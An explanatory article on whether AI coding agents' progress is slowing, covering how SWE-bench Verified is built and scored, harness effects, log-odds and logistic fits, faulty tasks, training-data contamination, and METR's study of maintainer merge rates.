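# Is AI coding agents' progress on benchmarks slowing? Reading pass-rate curves and logistic fits

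## What do coding benchmarks measure, and what would count as slowing?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read, edit and test code by itself. Researchers compare agents on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of programming tasks, by counting how many each agent completes. They then plot the scores against the models' release dates and look for signs in the curve that progress is steady, speeding up or slowing.

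Much of the argument about slowing concerns the SWE-bench family of benchmarks. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) assembled 2,294 tasks from real software projects. Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96% of them, or about 45. By February 2026 the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller, cleaned-up version, was 80.9%, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described progress on it as having slowed. Judging that claim requires knowing how the score is produced and on what scale the slowing appears.

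### From a bug report to a score

Open-source projects keep public lists of issues, which are bug reports or feature requests. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a proposed change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues that people resolved this way in 12 Python projects.

One of the 500 comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Robert Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that Django accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. Django checked each name against a text pattern ending in a dollar sign, which in Python matches at the end of the text and also just before a final line break. Grosse suggested ending the pattern with `\Z` instead, which matches only at the end of the text.

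The agent receives the text of the report and Django's code from before the repair. It doesn't see the human repair or the tests used to grade its work. It has to find the right file among thousands, understand the fault and edit the code. The human programmer replaced the dollar sign with `\Z` in two patterns, one for plain English usernames and one for usernames in any script.

The grading software then applies the agent's change and runs two groups of hidden tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch changes that break something else. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of Django's test file from a later release, includes the tests for this bug. For each of the two patterns, a test submits "trailingnewline" followed by a line break and requires an error, while names such as "jean-marc"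 must still be accepted. An agent that fixed only one pattern would fail the whole task, since the benchmark gives no partial credit. An agent that copied Grosse's suggestion, which also changed the start of the pattern, would pass, because the tests run the code and don't compare its text with the human fix.

Jimenez and colleagues produced such tasks in bulk from about 90,000 pull requests. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, then ran those tests on the code before and after each change. They kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass. Many of the remaining tasks were still unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 of them. Three people independently rated whether each task's issue was too vague and whether its tests would reject valid solutions, and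 one severe rating was enough to discard the task. The screening removed 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks from the remainder, though a later audit found faulty tasks among those too.

Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small repairs. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the people who screened the tasks expected 39% to take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and another 52% to take between 15 minutes and an hour. They expected only three tasks to take more than four hours. Nearly half of all the tasks come from Django. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can fix small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects, but much weaker evidence that it can design a new system or work in a company's private code.

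The pass rate is the share of tasks that the agent solves, so an agent that solves 400 out of 500 tasks has a pass rate of 80%. Moving from 80% to 85% is a gain of five percentage points, and each task adds 0.2 points. If we treat the 500 tasks as a sample from a larger pool of similar bugs, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a one-point gap between two models is little evidence that one is better.

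### What goes into each point on the plot

A language model cannot open a file or run a test without software around it. This software, called the harness (or "scaffold" in many sources), gives the model its instructions and tools and sets its limits. The research organisation Epoch AI documents its own runs in *SWE-bench Verified*, and the harness it describes is fairly plain. After each action, the model sees the output and a reminder of how much text it may still process. It has a command line and two editing tools but no internet access, and Epoch AI deletes the project's later history so that the model cannot look up the human-written fix.

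The same model can score very differently in different harnesses. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7 scored 62.3% in one harness and 70.2% in another, while GPT-4o scored 23% in one and 33.2% in another. The most extreme case in OpenAI's 2024 announcement is GPT-4, which scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one on an easier 300-task subset. Epoch AI's scores rose significantly when it rebuilt its harness in February 2026. A curve that combines scores from before and after such a change will show a jump caused by the harness rather than the models. For this reason, SWE-bench's maintainers publish a separate ranking in which every model uses the same minimal harness, but they warn that results from the harness's two major versions are not necessarily comparable.

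The number of tasks also varies slightly. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477. Epoch AI calculates that its omissions could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and expects the actual effect to be much smaller.

Analysts also have to choose which models to plot. Many analyses keep only frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model when they came out. If four successive releases score 50, 47, 58 and 55%, only the first and third are frontier models. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) kept 15 of 28 models on this basis in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* The choice affects the curve's shape because developers also release small, cheap models. A cluster of these late in the series would bend the curve downwards even if the best agents were still improving.

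### Log-odds and the logistic curve

Percentage points are an awkward unit near 0 and 100%, where there is little room left to move, so statisticians often use log-odds instead. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A pass rate of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A pass rate of 80% has odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.39, and a pass rate of 20% has log-odds of −1.39. The scale stretches out the extremes, so a ten-point rise from 50 to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while one from 89 to 99% adds 2.50.

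The logistic curve, which many sources call a sigmoid, has the formula

$$y = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(x - x_0)}}$$

Here $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ sets the steepness and $x_0$ is the inflection point, where the curve has reached half its ceiling and is rising fastest. With a ceiling of 100% and a steepness of 1, the curve is at 1.8% four units before the inflection point and 4.7% three units before it, so early growth looks almost exponential. At one, two, three and four units past the inflection point, the curve is at 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. On the log-odds scale, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% is a straight line with slope $k$, but one with a lower ceiling levels off. If the ceiling is 90%, it levels off at log-odds of 2.20.

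### Two uses of the same curve

Debates about AI progress use this formula for two unrelated jobs, sometimes within a single paper.

One job is to describe how an agent's success falls as tasks get longer. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has skilled people do software tasks against the clock and then gives the same tasks to agents. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted this equation to each agent's results:

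$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, $t$ is the time a person needs and $p$ is the agent's chance of success. The fit yields $\beta$, which measures how sharply success drops with task length, and $h$, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR calls $h$ the time horizon. Suppose an agent has a time horizon of one hour and its log-odds of success fall by 0.8 each time the task doubles in length. It then succeeds on 69% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks, 31% of two-hour tasks and 17% of four-hour tasks. The fit doesn't use release dates, which enter only when someone plots the finished estimates, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

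The other use of a logistic curve is to describe how capability changes over calendar time. Ge and colleagues plotted METR's time horizon for each model against its release date and fitted a logistic curve to the points. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, which implies that growth was already slowing when they wrote. Kwa and colleagues had instead fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, which implies exponential growth with no ceiling, doubling every 207 days.

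The two kinds of logistic fit differ mainly in their ceilings. METR fits each agent's success rate against task length, and the ceiling is known in advance because an agent cannot succeed more than 100% of the time. Nobody knows the ceiling on time horizons, or whether one exists, so anyone fitting a logistic curve to them over calendar time has to estimate it from the data. A good fit to an agent's success rates is therefore not evidence that time horizons will plateau in the years ahead.

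The pass rate can follow an S-curve over time even while the time horizon grows exponentially. Suppose the time horizon in the example doubles every seven months. Each doubling adds 0.8 to the log-odds of success on every task, so the success rate on four-hour tasks rises from 17% to 31%, 50%, 69% and 83% at seven-month intervals, then approaches 100% more and more slowly.

### Checking a fitted curve

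A curve with enough adjustable parameters will pass close to almost any set of points, so a close fit alone is a poor reason to believe the curve. Cross-validation judges a curve by how well it predicts data left out of the fit. Suppose four models, released at equal intervals, score 40, 50, 60 and 70%. If the analyst hides the last score and fits the other three, a straight line correctly predicts 70%, while a flat line at their average predicts 50%, which is 20 points too low. The analyst repeats this for each score and prefers the curve with the smaller average error. Nguyen and Fithian split the data into five groups and hide one group at a time.

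The method also works at larger scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* covers 67,000 pass-or-fail results from 134 agents on the 500 tasks, and models the probability of a pass as a logistic function of the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. On the fifth of the results held back from the fit, the model gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. This is strong evidence that the model can predict which agent solves which task, but not that it can predict how next year's agents will perform. A more informative test of a forecast is to hold back the newest agents' results, because results from the middle of a series can be estimated from earlier and later ones.

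### Slowing, stalling and saturation

Progress is slowing if it continues at a lower rate than before, on a stated scale, and stalling if that rate has fallen to about zero. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* claims that merge rates, the share of tasks for which a maintainer would accept the agent's change, have stalled. Its evidence is a cross-validation test in which a flat line predicted held-out scores better than a gentle upward slope (a squared error of 0.0100 against 0.0129). With few data points, a flat line can predict better simply because the slope is hard to estimate, so the result does not prove that merge rates stayed the same.

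*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the scores of the top models, by default the best five, are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test allows. Five models bunched around 94% on a test with a ceiling of 95% would meet both conditions. If they were bunched around 60%, the paper would call the benchmark "stagnated", and something other than a lack of solvable tasks would have to explain the plateau.

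The words "on a stated scale" matter a good deal, as a made-up series of five releases shows.

| Pass rate | Gain in percentage points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds | Share of remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | | −1.39 | | |
| 40% | 20 | −0.41 | 0.98 | 25% |
| 60% | 20 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 33% |
| 75% | 15 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 38% |
| 85% | 10 | 1.73 | 0.64 | 40% |

In percentage points, the gains halve. In log-odds, they shrink by about a third, with most of that drop coming early and the last two steps nearly equal. A steady climb in log-odds between the same endpoints would have produced scores of 20, 35, 54, 72 and 85%, which are fairly close to the actual scores. Measured by failures, progress is accelerating, because each release removes a larger share of the failures its predecessor left, and this description is as correct as the other two.

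The real figures are less ambiguous. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI reported a score of 33.2% for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. The leading score was 74.9% about a year later and 80.9% six months after that. The gain per half-year fell from roughly 21 percentage points to 6, or from 0.90 to 0.35 in log-odds, and the share of failures removed fell from about 39% to 24%. The scores come from different harnesses, so the exact rates are rough, but a drop this large on all three scales counts as slowing on that benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks, OpenAI later reported that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of about 1.95 in log-odds per half-year. The slowdown on SWE-bench Verified could therefore come from the benchmark's own tasks and tests as easily as from the agents.

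## Why does a pass-rate curve flatten near the top?

A pass rate cannot go above 100%, so an agent that improves at a steady rate must eventually gain fewer points with each release. Faulty tasks make this happen sooner because they lower the highest achievable score. A curve can also flatten because agents are improving more slowly. All three causes produce a similar bend and can act at the same time, so you can't tell them apart from the plot alone.

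### How steady progress bends the curve

Suppose that the tasks in a benchmark vary in length, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. Let the lengths follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The median is 32 minutes and the standard deviation is two doublings, so about two-thirds of the tasks take between 8 and 128 minutes. Suppose also that an agent solves every task shorter than its time horizon and fails every longer one. Its pass rate is then

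$$P(h) = \Phi\left(\frac{\log_2 h - \log_2 32}{2}\right)$$

where $h$ is the horizon in minutes and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The table follows an agent whose horizon doubles eight times. The last two columns repeat the exercise for a benchmark on which 8% of the tasks are unsolvable.

| Horizon (minutes) | Pass rate | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Pass rate, 8% unsolvable | Gain in log-odds, 8% unsolvable |
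|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | | | 2% | |
| 4 | 7% | 4.4 | 1.12 | 6% | 1.12 |
| 8 | 16% | 9.2 | 0.97 | 15% | 0.96 |
| 16 | 31% | 15.0 | 0.86 | 28% | 0.84 |
| 32 | 50% | 19.1 | 0.81 | 46% | 0.77 |
| 64 | 69% | 19.1 | 0.81 | 64% | 0.72 |
| 128 | 84% | 15.0 | 0.86 | 77% | 0.67 |
| 256 | 93% | 9.2 | 0.97 | 86% | 0.57 |
| 512 | 98% | 4.4 | 1.12 | 90% | 0.38 |

The agent improves by the same factor in every row. Most tasks are of medium length, so a doubling brings many new tasks within reach in the middle of the range and few at either end. The last three gains grow when measured in log-odds, but in percentage points they shrink (15, 9 and 4), which could lead someone who saw only those figures to conclude that progress had collapsed.

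Real agents' success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, not abruptly at the horizon. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.8 each time task length doubles, the S-curve widens, and the climb from 16% to 84% takes nearly six doublings instead of four. The curve stays symmetric, so steady doubling of the horizon still produces pass-rate gains that grow and then shrink. The example also treats length as the only source of difficulty, though an agent may well manage a long routine task and fail a short one that depends on an obscure part of the code.

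The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are also more alike in length than those in the example. In the example, 29% of tasks take under 15 minutes, 38% take between 15 minutes and an hour, and 33% take longer. The engineers who screened the SWE-bench Verified tasks put 39%, 52% and about 9% in those groups. A lognormal distribution with a median of 19 minutes and a standard deviation of 1.2 doublings fits their estimates fairly well. On such a test, the idealised agent would climb from 16% to 84% in about two and a half doublings, so both the steep part and the flattening would come sooner. However, the estimates are unreliable. Brand and Denain report that when METR had engineers fix four of the tasks from the under-15-minutes group, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

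### Tasks that reject correct solutions

The 8% in the table represents tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, spread evenly over all lengths. These tasks are hard to notice in percentage points, because they shrink every gain by the same 8%. They are easier to see in the log-odds, where the last four doublings add 0.81, 0.86, 0.97 and 1.12 without these tasks, but 0.72, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.38 with them. An analyst who assumed a ceiling of 100% would mistake these shrinking gains for a slowdown in progress.

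Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 that between 5% and 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions at the time had solved, examined 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gave an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark, and applying it also to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved gave 10%. They counted borderline tasks as invalid to get an upper bound. In one such task, the issue describes a failure with negative hours, while the tests also check negative minutes, though a careful programmer might have handled both. Epoch AI still gives the 5–10% estimate on its benchmark page, which now carries the label "Flawed".

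OpenAI found considerably more faults in its February 2026 audit. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those selected and 16% of the whole benchmark.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require a particular implementation. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool in Pylint, a program that checks Python code, take account of type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so an agent that writes working code under any other name fails before any test runs. In another 26 tasks, the tests cover behaviour that the issue leaves out. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the human programmer fixed three bugs in one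 function, and the tests check all three even though the task describes only one. The remaining seven tasks have other problems.

If no agent could pass any of the 82 tasks, the ceiling would be 83.6%. Brand and Denain's range implies a ceiling of 90% to 95%. The estimates differ partly because calling a task "faulty" depends on a judgement about what a programmer should be able to infer. An agent can still pass a faulty task, for example by guessing the name of a function or fixing two neighbouring bugs that nobody mentioned.

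### Looking for a real loss of pace

One proposed test for real slowing uses the symmetry of the S-curve. If task lengths are lognormal and the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the upper half of the curve should mirror the lower half. An analyst can fit the curve to the early scores, extend it, and check whether later scores fall on it. Suppose the horizon in the example doubles every seven months. The climbs from 16% to 50% and from 50% to 84% then take 14 months each. If the doubling time lengthens to 14 months once the agent reaches 50%, the second climb takes 28 months, which stretches the upper half of the S.

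A difference between the lower and upper halves of the curve is only weak evidence of slowing, mainly because nobody knows the ceiling, the highest pass rate possible. If 8% of tasks are unsolvable, then even with no slowing, the climb from 16% to 50% takes 2.1 doublings and the climb from 50% to 84% takes 2.5. The gap is wider between 10% and 90%, with 2.7 doublings for the lower half and 3.8 for the upper. Estimating the ceiling from the same scores could allow for this, but then a real slowdown might be mistaken for a low ceiling. When the test's proposer fitted curves this way to four rankings, all four levelled off below 80%, and slowing seemed a more likely explanation than so many faulty tasks.

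Noise also matters more near the top. In the example, one percentage point corresponds to a twentieth of a doubling in the horizon at a pass rate of 50%, but to more than a third of a doubling at 98%. On a 500-task benchmark, one point is only five tasks. The expected symmetry also depends on the task lengths. If the benchmark's builders removed most of the long tasks, agents would get through the upper half of the curve early, which could hide a slowdown. Combining several benchmarks would average out some of the noise, but not a bias they share.

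Splitting the tasks by length is a more direct way to check whether agents are slowing. In the example, 31% of tasks take longer than 64 minutes. When the horizon doubles from 128 to 256 minutes, the overall pass rate rises by only 9 points, but the pass rate on these long tasks rises from 49% to 78%. If the agents were really slowing, progress on the long tasks would be slow too. If faulty tasks caused the flattening, every model would fail the same tasks, and a reviewer who read the rejected code would find much of it correct. The split by length has little statistical power on SWE-bench Verified because only about 45 of its tasks are estimated to take more than an hour, so a score of 50% on them has a standard error of about 7 points.

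### The scores on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was released in August 2024. Claude 2's 1.96% score from 2023 was on the original, unscreened benchmark, so it doesn't belong on the same curve. The table lists some of the leading scores that developers have reported for their own systems on SWE-bench Verified since its release.

| Date | Leading score | Failures per 500 tasks | Log-odds |
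|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.2% (GPT-4o) | 334 | −0.70 |
| August 2025 | 74.9% | 126 | 1.09 |
| February 2026 | 80.9% | 96 | 1.44 |
| April 2026 | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 31 | 2.73 |
| June 2026 | 95.5% (Claude Mythos 5) | 23 | 3.06 |
| July 2026 | 96.0% (Claude Opus 5) | 20 | 3.18 |

The flattening up to February 2026 also appears among the models of a single developer. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* collects nine scores that Anthropic reported for its Claude models between October 2024 and February 2026, rising from 22.0% to 81.42%. The early gains were 9 to 16 points each, and the later ones were 0.52 to 3.7 points. A bounded scale alone can hardly explain such small gains around 80%, since a full doubling in the worked example still adds 15 points, from 69% to 84%. Either the later releases were much smaller improvements,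 or something was keeping the models from solving the remaining tasks.

Faulty tasks could plausibly have held scores down. We can see how much of the flattening they could explain by dividing each score by an assumed ceiling, which gives the pass rate on the solvable tasks alone, and then comparing the gains in log-odds.

| Assumed ceiling | Gain per half-year, August 2024 to August 2025 | Gain in the half-year to February 2026 |
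|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 1.07 | 0.58 |
| 83.6% | 1.29 | 1.25 |

The pace roughly halved with any ceiling in Brand and Denain's range, but it barely changed under the assumption that all 82 tasks from OpenAI's audit were impossible. That low ceiling looked reasonable in February 2026, because leading models from different developers had clustered just below it. *Section 6*, an outside summary of Anthropic's later test results, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6%.

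Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so the ceiling could not have been 83.6%. Over a longer window that includes the slow half-year, from August 2025 to April 2026, the leading score gained 1.64 in log-odds. That is about 1.2 per half-year, which is faster than in the year before. The flattening at 80% was therefore temporary, although a run of similar scores from several developers had made it look like the end of the curve.

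Near the ceiling, the pass rate can still show that one agent is better than another, but the size of the difference is much harder to estimate. In the worked example, a rise from 80.8% to 93.9% corresponds to a horizon 2.6 times as long if every task is solvable, but 5.5 times as long if 5% are not. In the forum discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a commenter made a similar conversion, using task lengths estimated from the timestamps of programmers' saved changes, and got horizons of 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview. The commenter had never published the method because, without a known saturation point, the results "could really be anything".

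### When models have seen the answers

Claude Opus 5 failed an average of 20 tasks, so it must have passed at least 62 of the 82 in which OpenAI's reviewers had found serious faults. It may have inferred what the tests required from each project's conventions. It may also have remembered the answers, because the tasks come from public projects and its training data could have included the human fixes. Those fixes contain details that the issues leave out. This overlap with training data, called contamination, raises scores and can therefore hide a slowdown.

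OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 could see the human fix and had 15 turns to vary its approach. A second model judged how much each answer revealed, and for the strongest cases another check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't leaked the solution. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. Given only the ID of the Django task about usernames ending in a line break, Gemini 3 Flash returned the new text pattern and the exact line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's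 comment from a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't measure how much that raised their scores. A model that can reproduce a fix from memory may also be able to work it out. *BenchChecker* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect by removing the cases its method identifies as contaminated and recalculating the scores of the ten leading submissions. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, which would take a score of 80% down to about 71%. They fell by less than 10% on tasks of up to an hour, but by more than 20% on tasks of one to four hours. The longer group has only about 40 tasks, so a handful could account for the difference. If the pattern is real, though, memory helps most on the long tasks, where a slowdown should first appear.

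Other evidence concerns smaller hints. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models recalled the path of a file from their training data up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, against at most 53% for files from elsewhere. It also cites a manual check by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that 32.67% of successful patches had a solution in the issue or its comments. Brand and Denain argue that this second kind of leak is not a flaw, because people who report bugs often suggest a fix, and an agent in real use would see the suggestion too. A hint in the issue makes a task easier for every model, old or new, so it raises the whole curve and does little to explain why the curve flattens.

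Anthropic disputes that memorisation explains the jump to 93.9%, but acknowledges signs of it in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's tests and risks. In one task, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the human one and reproduced its helper functions exactly. To measure the effect, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the human repair and estimate the probability that the patch came from memory. A simpler program searched for copied comments. If either check flagged any attempt by any of the models being compared, Anthropic removed the task for all of them.

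Anthropic repeated the comparison with stricter and looser thresholds, and Mythos Preview stayed well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at all of them. The main threshold removed 8% to 15% of the tasks from each of three SWE-bench versions, and Mythos Preview's lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points before those tasks were removed. Anthropic adds that Mythos Preview made similar gains on internal tests that don't appear in any training data.

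The filter makes it unlikely that copied code accounts for most of the jump. It is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, since a model may remember a parameter name from the release notes and write the rest of the fix in its own way. Anthropic notes that as it put the flagged tasks back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's score held roughly steady. The newer model may have memorised some hard tasks that the older ones couldn't solve.

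### The end of the benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same, because some tests reject correct code and models had been exposed to the answers. It said the two problems are connected, since a model that remembers the human fix can pass a test that an equally able model without that memory would fail. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure during training and no longer showed meaningful improvements in practical software development.

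That conclusion was stronger than the evidence. An audit of 138 difficult tasks is weak evidence about the other 362, and the gain that Anthropic measured after filtering looks like a real improvement. But the case against using the score to judge the pace of progress is sound, because faulty tasks lower the score and memorisation raises it, both by unknown amounts. By early 2026, both errors were large compared with the few points between one release and the next.

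OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In its own checks, OpenAI found less contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete repair word for word. But SWE-bench Pro also had faulty tasks, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) later repaired or retired 480 of the 731.

Developers continued to publish scores on the old test, SWE-bench Verified. After the release of Mythos Preview, a SWE-bench co-creator who posts as ofirpress called the test saturated at 93.9%, but noted that developers below that level still had room to improve. Digital Applied (2026) lists Anthropic's next general releases below that level, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6%.

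The 93.9% was probably the last SWE-bench Verified score that was very informative about the frontier. In June, Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95% for Claude Fable 5. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported 96.0% for Claude Opus 5. These three scores differ by at most five tasks. Anthropic left SWE-bench Verified out of the July card's summary table, which begins with SWE-bench Pro.

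## Have the merge rates of AI-written code stopped rising?

SWE-bench's tests don't check whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions or leaves unrelated files alone, and maintainers reject working code for all of these reasons. A merge rate therefore measures useful work more closely. It also starts lower than the pass rate and has more room to rise, so a flat merge rate would be better evidence of a real slowdown than a flat score on SWE-bench Verified.

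The main data come from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a March 2026 study by METR. It found that merge rates were rising, though possibly more slowly than benchmark scores. Within days, the Entropic Thoughts blog argued from the same five data points that models had not improved at programming for over a year. The dispute is largely about how much one can infer from five points.

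### Four maintainers, three projects

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (machine learning), one from Sphinx (documentation) and one from pytest (software testing). Their projects account for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Five models had already attempted these issues in Epoch AI's benchmark runs: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR uploaded the models' changes to private copies of the projects, and the maintainers reviewed 296 of them on GitHub, much as they would any pull request.

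The reviews differed from normal practice. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks on such old versions of the code, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. It asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any, and didn't tell them who or what had written each change. Human contributors can normally respond to criticism, but the agents couldn't. If a change failed SWE-bench's own tests, METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected it.

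Reviewers are not always consistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them but rated them, on average, as 90% of the way to an acceptable change, which suggests that many rejections were over details. METR divides every model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% merge rate gets a normalised score of 50%.

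The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human fixes, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error bars don't include. This uncertainty affects the gap between merge rates and benchmark scores much more than the trend in merge rates, because a different baseline would rescale all five models' merge rates by the same factor.

### A clear gap and an unclear trend

The automated grader's scores averaged 24.2 points higher than the normalised merge rates, with a standard error of 2.7. The gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 points with a baseline of 81%, roughly the ends of the 95% interval for the human fixes, so it remains at either baseline. Scores also fell by roughly half when METR used a looser standard, counting any change that the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

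METR checked two other possible sources of error. The maintainers reviewed several solutions to the same issue, which might have made them harsher or more lenient over time, but the acceptance rate changed by 1.6 points per round, with a standard error of 3.7. The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid code on one issue. METR did not choose these changes at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true share as high as 19%. Correcting for the observed share made little difference to the results.

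The evidence on the trend is much weaker. METR fitted straight lines to both sets of scores against the models' release dates, and the merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's score. The standard error was 5.5, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only frontier models, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Results also differed between projects, as the table shows (standard errors in brackets).

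| Project | Grader's score minus merge rate, in points | Grader's trend minus merge-rate trend, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in all three projects, but on scikit-learn the merge rate rose faster than the grader's score. Each project had only one or two reviewers, so these differences may reflect individual taste as much as the code itself. METR calls its evidence for a slower trend weak.

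METR also converted the scores into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes according to the grader and 8 minutes according to the maintainers. METR warns against reading a trend into these figures. The tasks are too similar in length to estimate the horizons precisely, so its 95% interval for the difference in doubling time runs from −158 to 2 months.

Without normalisation, the trend difference is 15.5 points a year with a standard error of 4.6, which looks much firmer. Part of that difference arises because an agent that matched the human fixes exactly would still score only 68% on the raw scale. Normalising divides the merge rate by 0.68, which steepens its trend, leaves the grader's trend unchanged, and reduces the difference between them by 5.9 points a year. This implies that the merge rate rose by about 12.5 raw points a year, or 18 normalised points, while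 the grader's score rose by about 28.

### The case for no improvement

Entropic Thoughts looked only at the merge rates, not the grader's scores. To the author, the rates seemed to step up towards the end of 2024 and then stay level, where METR had drawn a gentle slope. The author tested this impression with cross-validation, leaving out one model at a time and predicting its merge rate from the others. The square root of the average squared error gives the typical prediction error in percentage points.

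| Curve | Average squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| Step | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Constant | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

Both curves that are flat after early 2025 fit the data better than the line, and the author concluded that language models "have not improved in their programming abilities for over a year".

The best and worst curves differ by 1.4 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in each score. A model with a 30% merge rate on 95 issues has a standard error of 4.7 points, or about 7 after normalisation. Testing on another 95 issues of the same kind could easily change the order of the three curves.

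The same reasoning would also rule out the step that the author had seen in the plot, because the constant beat the step too. Models would then not have improved since June 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the number of changes that passed the tests, which rose from 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's figures imply an average raw merge rate of about 23%. If every model had been at 23%, the maintainers would have accepted about 34% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's passing changes and 72% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, a slightly higher rate than for the human fixes.

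Some commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, suspected a calculation error. They reasoned that a step can never fit worse than a constant, because a step with two equal levels is a constant. This is true of the data used to fit the curve, but an extra parameter can make predictions of left-out data worse. Leaving out Claude 3.5 Sonnet also creates a problem for the step, because it was the only one of the five models released before the end of 2024 and so provides all the data on the lower level. The post doesn't explain what the step predicted in that case.

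### How one early model decides the contest

The line's poor showing comes mostly from the spacing of the release dates. In a fit to a few points, an isolated point at one end can tilt the whole line. Statisticians measure this influence by a point's leverage, which is how far the fitted line moves at that point when the point's own score moves by one unit. For a straight line through $n$ points, it is

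$$h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2}$$

where $x_i$ is the model's release date and $\bar{x}$ is the average release date. The scores don't enter the formula. A point at the average date has the lowest possible leverage, $1/n$, while a leverage of 1 means that the line must pass through the point.

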